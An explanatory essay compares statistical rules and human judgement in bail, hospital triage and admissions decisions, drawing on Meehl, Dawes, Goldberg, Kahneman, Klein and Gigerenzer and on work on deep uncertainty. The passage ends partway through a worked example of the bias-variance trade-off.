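# Human judgement and algorithms in high-stakes decisions: when should people keep the final say?

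## What the question means and when a decision is well-defined

The final say is the authority to settle a case, including the power to reject an algorithm's recommendation. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction or a decision. A table of points that a clerk adds up by hand and a large language model both count. Much of the research concerns statistical rules, which combine the facts of a case using a formula fitted to past outcomes or checked against them. Courts consult such rules when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, hospitals use them to identify patients who may be deteriorating, and employers, lenders and welfare agencies use them to sort applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 per cent of the United States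 population lives in jurisdictions with risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. Each of these institutions has to decide whether a person may overrule the formula, and in which cases.

### Four arrangements

Bail decisions can range from fully human to fully automated. A judge may decide alone, from the file and the lawyers' arguments. A judge may also receive a risk score with the file as advice, but nothing happens to the defendant until the judge acts. Under an override arrangement, the algorithm's output takes effect unless a person overrules it, perhaps with written reasons. Finally, the algorithm may decide alone, with no person reviewing the case before the result takes effect.

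A person formally holds the final say in every arrangement except the one where the algorithm decides alone. A judge who is advised by an algorithm and a judge who can override one can reach the same decisions, but their defaults differ. The advised judge has to make a decision to settle the case, whereas the algorithm's decision stands if the judge with an override does nothing.

When an algorithm decides alone, people cannot override it in a particular case, but they still control it in other ways. Legislators, managers and engineers choose the outcome it predicts, the data it uses and the cut-off above which it triggers action, and they can withdraw it. For example, a hospital board could still vote to retire a bad rule for allocating beds, but a doctor could not give the last bed to the patient the rule ranked second.

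### Prediction and decision

Deciding what to do requires a view of what the possible outcomes are worth, which a prediction of what will happen doesn't provide. At the pretrial stage, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge then chooses among release without conditions, release under supervision or some other condition, money bail and detention, and the predicted probability alone doesn't determine that choice.

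Whether to detain a defendant depends on the relative harms of detention and absconding as well as the chance of absconding. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will abscond if released, *H* the harm if that happens, and *D* the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. If jail reliably prevents absconding, detention does less harm than release only when *p* is greater than *D*/*H*. Suppose two judges both accept a risk score of 20 per cent. One thinks absconding is ten times as bad as detention, so her threshold is 10 per cent and she detains the defendant. The other thinks it is only twice as bad, so his threshold is 50 per cent and he releases the defendant. Better data on absconding would not resolve their disagreement about the relative harms. An algorithm that outputs "detain" also has such a ratio built into it, even if its designers never discussed one.

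Liu and colleagues also argue that a model can predict accurately without improving anyone's outcome. A doctor can know that a patient is in danger without knowing whether a given treatment would help. They conclude that designers should distinguish between the prediction, the support it gives to a decision-maker, the final decision and the outcome, and should judge a system by its effect on outcomes.

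### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

A decision can be easy even when the outcome it depends on is very hard to predict. Anyone who guesses the roll of a fair die will be wrong five times in six, and studying past rolls won't improve on that. But a gambler who cares only about money in the long run should accept odds of seven to one on a six and refuse odds of four to one, because the break-even odds are five to one.

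The economist Frank Knight based a theory of business profit on the difference between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot (Knight, 1921). People can measure a risk because they know, by calculation or from statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They cannot form such a group under uncertainty, generally because the situation is too nearly unique. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives examples of both. Anyone can calculate the odds of a perfect die without throwing it, while insurers have to estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat breakage as a cost like labour or materials. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty, because too few past decisions resemble his closely enough to provide useful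 statistics.

Knight qualified the distinction. Uniqueness is a matter of degree, and we can always form a class if we define similarity loosely enough. For example, somebody could count how many factory extensions have succeeded. The manufacturer will also estimate his own chances and act on the estimate. Knight thought that for a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He also noticed that we can group decisions by the person who makes them instead of by situation, and ask how often that person's judgements have been right. Such a track record lets us compare a human forecaster with an algorithm even on events that each happen only once.

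A person whose choices satisfy the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 behaves as though she had a probability for every relevant state of the world and chose whatever had the highest expected value to her. This would seem to leave no room for Knight's uncertainty if the theory applied everywhere, but Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage confined it to what he called small worlds and thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it elsewhere. The axioms require only that choices be consistent with each other, so a roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy them and still have the odds wrong.

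Consistency also takes work because, on Binmore's reading, the decision-maker has to consider all the news she might later receive, ask what she would then believe, and revise her gut feelings until those beliefs are consistent with each other. She can do that only if she can list the possibilities beforehand. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the two proverbs Savage used to contrast small and large worlds. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, but a large world has bridges that one cannot cross until one comes to them. Savage's distinction depends on whether anyone can write down in advance what might happen, while Knight's depends on whether anyone can measure the odds.

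### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts who work on climate, water or transport face both difficulties, as well as parties who want different things. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate, how probable the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* keeps nearly the same definition and recommends policies that work reasonably well across many futures over the policy that is best for one forecast.

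This definition is broader than Knight's because it includes disagreement about value. A decision with well-measured odds can still be deeply uncertain if the parties cannot agree on what the outcomes are worth. The two bail judges face a mild version of this problem. Ignorance and disagreement need different remedies, and more data will often help only with ignorance.

Marchau, Walker and two co-authors grade uncertainty on a four-level scale in the opening chapter of a 2019 book on uncertainty. At level 1, the past is a good guide, as with mail delivery. At level 2, people can assign probabilities to what may happen, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At level 3, there are a few plausible futures without probabilities, and keeping an umbrella in the car is a sensible response. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where there are many plausible futures or people know only that they do not know.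 They apply the scale separately to the outside world, the workings of the system, its outcomes, and the weights people give those outcomes, so a decision may be at level 2 for its outcomes and level 4 for the weights.

Their example of ignored uncertainty is the Channel Tunnel. Most forecasts of its passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry companies might make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. The forecasts were wrong because the models omitted these factors, and careful statistics on everything else could not correct for that.

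### Four tests

These ideas give four tests of whether a decision is well-defined. The aim is agreed if the people with a legitimate stake in the decision want broadly the same thing and would rank the main outcomes similarly. The outcome is measurable if someone can later observe, in each case, whether the decision served that aim, without relying on a proxy that fails to capture it. The feedback is usable if results arrive soon enough, in enough cases and with clear enough causes to correct later decisions. The conditions are stable if new cases resemble those that people, or a rule, have learned from.

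*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026), a position paper on AI assistants, makes a similar distinction. It argues that AI agents do well where a software test, a proof checker or a simulator can easily check their work. Decisions under deep uncertainty have contested objectives, and feedback on them is slow and mixes the effects of several causes. Jain adds that these decisions are hard to reverse, but that affects the stakes, not whether a decision is well-defined. A surgeon, for example, can face a well-defined decision that she can never undo.

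Stability is the easiest of the four to take for granted. Liu and colleagues warn that developers usually build a model for a different population or setting from the one where an institution later uses it, so the accuracy a vendor reports may not carry over. They give the example of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients. These figures don't isolate the effect of the change of setting, but they show why a hospital should test a model on its own patients.

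### One hospital, twice

Suppose that, in an ordinary winter, a hospital has one of its twenty intensive-care beds free and two patients who need it. The doctors have a statistical rule that colleagues fitted to admissions from the past ten winters. It gives an older woman with pneumonia a 40 per cent chance of survival with the bed and 10 per cent without it. It gives a younger man 70 per cent with the bed and 50 per cent without it. He is more likely to survive either way, but the bed raises her chances by 30 percentage points and his by only 20. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, she should have the bed.

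The staff broadly agree on that aim. Some would give extra weight to the years a patient has ahead, and they might choose the man, but the dispute seldom has to be settled because the hospital can usually send the second patient to a neighbouring hospital. The outcome is measurable because the records show who was alive after ninety days, though they contain less about how well those patients were. Feedback comes within months from several hundred patients. But nobody sees how a patient who was refused a bed would have fared in it, so statisticians have to estimate that from similar patients who arrived when the unit had room. Conditions are stable enough because treatments and staff change little, although the strain of influenza changes from year to year. The decision is well-defined, even though the woman who gets the bed is still more likely to die than to live. Her position resembles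 that of the gambler with the die, except that people know her odds less exactly.

Now suppose the same hospital is in the first weeks of an outbreak of an unknown disease. The neighbouring hospitals are full, so giving one patient a bed today may leave none for another tomorrow. Colleagues who agreed all winter now disagree about whether nurses who caught the disease at work should come first, and whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient for another with better prospects. Nobody wrote the winter policy with these choices in mind. The hospital can still count deaths, but without a reliable test the doctors cannot be sure who has the disease, and they do not know what state the survivors will be in a year later.

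Feedback is even worse. Most of the first patients are still on ventilators, and the cases that have ended were unusually quick. Treatment also changes from week to week, so a death in the first week is poor evidence of how patients will do in the third. Conditions may not be stable either. The rule's formula comes from other illnesses, so an oxygen reading that meant danger in pneumonia may mean something different in this illness. Admissions next week may also double or fall.

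The rule will still produce a number for each patient, and so will an experienced doctor, if pressed. Both numbers are estimates in Knight's sense, because there is no adequate group of similar cases to base them on. Some later decisions, the bridges in the proverb Savage discussed, also still can't be foreseen. For example, the hospital may run short of oxygen before it runs short of beds, and then face a choice that nobody had listed.

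A decision can fail some of the four tests and pass others, and a failure can be temporary. While a hospital is dealing with a new disease, its rule for heart attacks may still work. After some months and many thousands of recorded cases, the odds of surviving the new disease become measurable, and that part of the decision moves back towards ordinary risk. Whether nurses should come first remains in dispute, because survival data cannot settle it. Failing the tests also doesn't show that the doctor will do better than the rule, since the doctor's experience, like the rule's data, comes from other diseases.

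There are four positions on who should have the final say. The first is that the statistical rule should decide, because people who override it usually make its decisions worse. The second is that people should stay in charge when the situation is new or poorly defined, as in the hospital's first weeks with the unknown disease. The third is that people should stay in charge however accurate the algorithm is, because institutions owe a human decision to those whose lives they affect. The fourth is that people and algorithms should share the decision, each contributing what they do best.

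## The case for letting a statistical rule decide

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and counted one of them in the clinicians' favour. Grove and Meehl (1996) corrected that study's score in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. By their corrected count, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinical one in every study.

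Professionals who use both a formula and their own judgement still have to choose when the two disagree about a case, though they often say they don't. Grove and Meehl accept that research can use both, since a hunch can suggest a statistic and a statistic can suggest a hunch. But suppose a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the admissions committee reads the same file and predicts that she will do badly. The school can't both admit and reject her. Grove and Meehl think it should follow the method with the better record, which is nearly always the formula.

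People still have a lot to do when a statistical rule decides. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, casts the expert as a scientist who looks for new facts worth including and better ways of combining them. The expert no longer decides how to combine the facts in each case.

### Comparing people with rules fairly

A fair test requires the person and the rule to predict the same outcome for the same people. Someone who can skip the hard cases will look more accurate than she is. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 favourable or unfavourable facts applied to each man. Three prison psychiatrists predicted successes slightly better than this tally and failures much worse. They also left a sizeable fraction of the men undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

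The person should also have at least the information the formula uses. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college grades from each student's aptitude score and school record, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only the score and the record, and did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Finally, researchers should test a formula on cases they did not use to build it, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the original sample.

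A statistical rule can still use impressions that only a person can form. Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of information from the way it is combined, and a formula can include a nurse's description of a patient as withdrawn. One early formula for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 ratings, most of them clinical judgements. Among patients who went into remission, the formula's predictions were correct for about 90 per cent and the psychiatrists' for about 52 per cent.

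William Grove and four colleagues combined such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, published in full in 2000. They found 136 studies in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour. These contained 617 separate comparisons, on subjects ranging from diagnosis and parole violations to job training and bankruptcy. They took the median difference in accuracy for each study and counted one method as clearly better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. According to Grove and Meehl's summary, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. In the full report, mechanical prediction had an average advantage of about 10 per cent.

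Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had no subject or profession in common. They attributed those eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. More experience or training made little difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

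Because there are so many ties, the evidence that clinicians seldom do better than the formula is much stronger than the evidence that they usually do worse. Grove and Meehl award ties to the formula because it is generally cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to prefer the formula in a tie, but an institution that values something else about the human decision could reasonably prefer the clinician.

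A single accuracy figure can also hide a difference in caution. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) suggests that doctors and diagnostic rules differ mainly because they use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. As with the two bail judges, the better choice depends on how the harm of missing a disease compares with the harm of treating a healthy person.

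### Why simple rules do so well

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at spotting the facts that matter but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors rated various features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

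Goldberg asked whether a formula could improve on an expert even if nobody knew the right answers. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic based on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on those scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. This gave him 29 formulas, each a model of one psychologist, without using any information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

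When he checked the models and the psychologists against the diagnoses, 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. He then built models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, and the model was still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

The improvement was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research on judgement to show where it came from:

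accuracy of the judge = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

accuracy of the model = *G* × *Rₑ*

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the judge's model agrees with that best sum. *Rₛ* is how well the model predicts the judge's own ratings, so it falls when she is inconsistent. *C* is any skill she has that a weighted sum can't capture, such as recognising an informative combination of scores.

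For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *Rₑ* was 0.46, and their product gives the model's accuracy, 0.31. Multiplying by her *Rₛ* of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24. Her additional skill added about 0.05, which brings her own accuracy to roughly 0.29, close to the measured average. Replacing her with the model therefore gained about 0.07 by removing her departures from her usual method, and lost about 0.05 by leaving out what she knew beyond the model.

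Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. This panel scored 0.35, which was better than the typical model. A model of the panel was slightly less accurate than the panel itself. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, but it required 29 people to read every file. A simple formula that Goldberg had built earlier using the diagnoses themselves scored 0.44.

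Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan wondered whether the models worked because they preserved the judges' expertise. To find out, they made formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each fact, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. Dawes reports these correlations with the actual outcomes:

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
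|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. The judges' particular weights therefore added little beyond knowing which facts were relevant and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The human figure in the last row is the least reliable, because it comes from an admissions committee's ratings of only 23 students.

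Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if someone has chosen its weights to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights come from anywhere else. Equal weights do well because most sensible sets of weights rank people in nearly the same order. For example, if two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second twice. Dawes also suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before they can be expected to beat equal weights on new cases. The 861 psychiatric patients were plenty for 11 scores, and there the fitted weights clearly beat equal weights. The grades came from only 90 students, with 10 facts about each, which gives nine cases for each fact.

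Anyone can compute such a score by hand. Dawes describes one applicant with 750 on a graduate admissions test and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If the university added the raw numbers, grades would barely affect the total, so it first converts each number to a distance from the average applicant in standard deviations, a measure of how widely applicants differ. Suppose the average test score is 650 with a standard deviation of 100, and the average grade is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant gets (750 − 650) / 100 = +1.0 for the test and (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.2 = −1.0 for grades, a total of 0. The second gets +0.3 for the test and +1.0 for grades, a total of +1.3, and ranks higher.

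The formula subtracts any fact that counts against the outcome. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells an example in which Dawes predicted whether couples were happy from how often they had sex minus how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples in the first sample argued more often than they had sex, and only 2 of the 30 happy couples did.

### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up Dawes's result in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he says that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as one fitted to the original sample (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*). In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made inconsistency their main criticism of human judgement. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. For example, two assessors may disagree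 about a file, or one assessor may reach different conclusions about the same file on Monday and Friday.

Suppose many assessors separately estimate how many weeks an injured worker will be off work. Their estimates are 5 weeks too high on average, which is their bias. They also differ from each other with a standard deviation of 10 weeks, which is their noise. Each assessor's error is the shared 5 weeks plus a personal deviation, and these deviations average out to zero. If we square the errors and take the mean, the terms that multiply the bias by the deviations cancel, leaving:

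mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This leaves out error that nobody could avoid, such as the effect of an infection the worker catches later. The assessors score 5² + 10² = 125. A rule that is 8 weeks too high but gives the same answer every time scores 8² + 0² = 64, which is better despite its larger bias. Training that removed the assessors' bias entirely would only lower their score to 100.

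By the same arithmetic, a group of people could beat the rule. If three assessors work independently and the institution averages their estimates, the squared noise falls to a third and their score is 25 + 33 = 58, which is better than the rule's. Goldberg's panel of psychologists likewise beat the typical model. The argument from noise is therefore strongest against a single person deciding alone, which is how most institutions decide most cases.

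It also depends on knowing the rule's bias. An institution can measure noise without learning the right answer, by giving the same file to several people, but it can't measure bias that way. If the rule were 12 weeks too high instead of 8, it would score 144 and do worse than the assessors, and the institution could discover this only from the workers' actual return dates.

### Checking and correcting a rule

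A written rule treats two people with the same recorded facts alike. An outsider can change one fact in a file, run the rule again and see what difference it makes. An official is much harder to test this way, because she may remember the first file and may not know how much weight she gives each fact. This advantage is greatest when the rule is a short table of points. An outsider can rerun a complex model just as easily, but may struggle to understand why its output changed.

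A formula is also easier to correct than a person's judgement. Grove and Meehl say that a clinic can check a borrowed formula by having a trainee or a clerk tally its hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. If the tally shows that the formula gives some fact too little weight, a statistician can change the weight, and the change applies to every later case. People don't reliably apply what they learn. In an earlier experiment by Goldberg, judges learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each of 861 judgements but still did much worse than a simple formula that weighted its inputs equally.

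Grove and Meehl also complain that clinicians who refuse a formula because nobody has tested it in their own clinic have seldom tested their own judgement there. The complaint is fair, but it supports testing both, since a clinic that has tested neither has little evidence about which to prefer.

Dawes saw accuracy as a matter of fairness. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask how they could tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, and that they couldn't have told from an interview either. Her grades recorded several years of work, and he thought it conceited, and therefore unethical, for a committee to believe it could judge her better from half an hour of conversation. He thought that if adding up a few numbers gives the best available prediction, an institution that uses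 any other method is cheating the people it serves.

### Broken legs

Clinicians often object that they treat individuals, while statistics describe groups. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he will never repeat the choice. The objection is stronger when someone knows a fact about the individual that the formula leaves out.

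Meehl raised this problem himself in 1954. He imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If we then learn that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, we should obviously ignore the formula. Each such fact may be too rare to include, but there are many kinds of them, so together they could affect a fair number of cases. In the example of the hospital in winter, the older woman's better odds of benefiting from the bed would no longer matter if she had refused intensive care.

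Grove and Meehl reply that people find too many exceptions to the formula. Suppose a parole board and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. In each of the other 20 cases, exactly one of them is right. If the board is right in 12 of these, it makes four more correct predictions than the formula overall. But comparative studies show that people rarely outperform formulas, so Grove and Meehl conclude that when people depart from the formula, they tend to be wrong. People don't notice this because they remember the cases where they would have corrected the formula and forget the ones where they would have introduced an error.

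That conclusion is too strong for the studies that ended in a tie. If the board and the formula were equally accurate, the board must have been right in about half of their disagreements, so its departures did little harm or good on balance. Grove and Meehl also concede that many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The person may have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Deliberate overrides for a real broken leg could be right most of the time without raising the board's overall accuracy, if a larger number of careless disagreements offset them. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, though researchers have since examined actual overrides in bail courts.

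They therefore allow overrides but set a high threshold. In Meehl's example, anyone can see that the man is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that this makes him unlikely to go out to the cinema. But a parole officer who thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart may be wrong, and she doesn't know how often a change of heart keeps people out of prison. Dawes adds that exceptions harm other people. A university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, whose own talents it may never have looked for.

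### What the position assumes

The comparative studies needed an outcome that researchers could record and score, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a parole violation. They therefore cover decisions that meet at least one test of a well-defined decision, and they can't show that a rule does better when nobody can tell who was right. Accurate predictions also don't show that the outcome was worth predicting. For example, a university could predict first-year grades very well and still admit the wrong students.

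Dawes thinks rules can help even without a measured outcome. Graduate schools would like to predict how fully their students will develop over a career, but nobody has a good definition of that, and the results would take decades. The schools can still list facts that probably predict it and add them with equal weights. This at least removes noise, and Goldberg's models show that consistency can help even when nobody has used the outcomes to set the weights. But Goldberg knew his models worked only because he could check them against the diagnoses, and a school without something similar can't check its list.

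Dawes also applies the method to a dispute about values. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet that would stop attackers more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers gave all three equal weight. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council adopted it.

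The procedure helped because it separated deciding what a bullet should do from judging what each bullet does. But equal weights were not neutral. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so counting both gave that shared concern about two-thirds of the total. The parties could accept these weights because the winning bullet improved on the old one for everybody. If the hospital has to choose between a nurse and a patient with better prospects, no option will satisfy both sides, and giving equal weight to occupation and survival would itself be a contested moral choice.

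The position also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Grove and Meehl recommend checking a formula periodically, and they point out that change makes a clinician's experience out of date too. They expect formulas with equal weights to lose less accuracy when conditions change than those with finely fitted weights, and some defenders of human judgement say the same of simple rules of thumb. After a major change, such as a new probation law, they say researchers must study the formula again and update it. That takes time, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes of new cases. An official who reads the law can know on the first day that the formula may be wrong, though she may have no better estimate.

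## The case for human judgement when the situation is new or poorly defined

When patients arrive with an unknown disease, a hospital's statistical rule keeps producing survival estimates, but a doctor can notice that the illness is different and stop using the rule. Defenders of human judgement argue that a formula's past accuracy is a less reliable guide the more new cases differ from its data, so more depends on someone who can work out what is happening.

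The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a broad version of this argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They think that for many important decisions nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities, and that a decision-maker should start by asking what is going on. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to send troops to a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. They had no group of similar houses to check these estimates against, and Obama later complained that the estimates disguised the uncertainty.

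Obama still needed at least a rough view of the odds to decide whether they justified risking the troops. The example is a good reason to distrust a precise probability when nobody can say where it came from. But we need evidence about experts at work to show that people decide well without one.

### Fire commanders and nurses

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying such experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which he wrote with Kahneman, describes a study he and two colleagues did of firefighting commanders, who rarely have time to list their options. The researchers expected a commander to compare two options at most, but he usually considered only one. He recognised the fire as a familiar kind, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't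 fix the first. More than ten years of real and imagined fires had taught the commanders how flames spread and what a house looks like when it is about to collapse.

Other researchers interviewed nurses who looked after newborn babies in intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests turned positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When the researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula that used only the published signs would have left out the others. But once the researchers had written the signs down, hospitals could teach them to new nurses, and a statistician could have added them to a formula.

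Neither study compared the experts with a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, then compare them with less skilled people in the same job. Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas was a harder test, because a clinician can outperform every novice in the clinic and still do worse than a weighted sum of the facts. The fire commanders are evidence that people can decide well when no formula is available.

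### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman's early experience was the opposite of Klein's. While serving in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

The two men expected to disagree when they compared their views, but found that they mostly agreed. Both accept the economist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind. On this account, an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between signs a person could detect and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice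 with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. A poker player may lose a hand after playing it well, but over thousands of hands she can learn which bets are good. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein think that long-term political events and the future prices of individual stocks are close to unpredictable, so nobody can develop much skill at predicting them.

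People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

An expert can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition she is having. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is limited and poor in quality. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring confidence and examining the environment and the person's history of learning in it. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which they cite, found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges.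 Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they are skilled at some tasks but not others.

According to Kahneman and Klein, people who build an algorithm need a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, conditions that are unlikely to change, and confidence that they have listed the right facts. An unknown disease fails to meet most of these requirements. Considered alone, that would favour relying on the doctor's judgement.

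### Novelty weakens experts too

Like a formula, expert intuition depends on learning from a stable past, and even a veteran intensive-care doctor has had no practice or feedback on a new disease. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters can't judge from their experience of other burning buildings when this one will fall. So a formula becoming unreliable isn't enough reason to let people decide instead.

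Klein answers that good experts notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Some physicians are skilled at seeing that a patient fits no category they know, and then search deliberately for the right diagnosis. This is an advantage over a formula that can't take into account a fact its designers left out. But a doctor can notice that the winter rule doesn't fit without knowing who will survive, so a hospital could reasonably let her suspend the rule while placing little trust in her own predictions.

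Kahneman worries about professionals who use their knowledge where it doesn't apply. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company's products will sell may wrongly assume that he can also judge whether its shares are cheap. The experts Klein studies seem less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their field, perhaps because they learn of their errors quickly and bear some of the consequences. Judges and admissions officers seldom get such feedback, so an institution has less reason to assume that they will recognize when a case is beyond their expertise.

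Kahneman and Klein both want people to supervise algorithms and watch for changes in the environment, but they warn that supervisors tend to become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

### Why a crude rule can beat a fitted one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends human rules of thumb on different grounds. He calls them heuristics, simple procedures that ignore part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when the information takes no effort to obtain. They attribute this to the trade-off between bias and variance, which affects any method that fits a formula to data.

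Suppose many hospitals each collect the records of 30 patients from the same population, and each uses the same method to fit a formula for how long a patient will need intensive care. Consider one kind of patient, whose stay really averages 10 days. The hospitals' formulas give different predictions for him because each hospital happened to see different people. The bias of the method is the gap between the average of these predictions and 10. Its variance is how widely the predictions spread around their own average, measured as the mean squared distance from it. A hospital that uses the method should then expect:

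mean squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error

The last term comes from differences between patients that no formula could predict. The rest is calculated as it was for the assessors of injured workers, except that the variation is between formulas fitted to different samples instead of between people.

This comparison of two methods leaves out the unavoidable error, which is the same for both. A flexible formula uses many facts and can follow almost any pattern, so its predictions average 10 days and it has no bias. With only 30 patients to learn from, its predictions have a standard deviation of 5 days, which is a variance of 25. A crude rule predicts 7 days for every patient of this kind, whatever the records contain, so it has a bias of 3 days and no variance. Its expected squared error is therefore 9, compared with 25 for the formula. If each hospital had 300 patients, the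 formula's variance would fall to about 2.5, making its error much smaller than the rule's.

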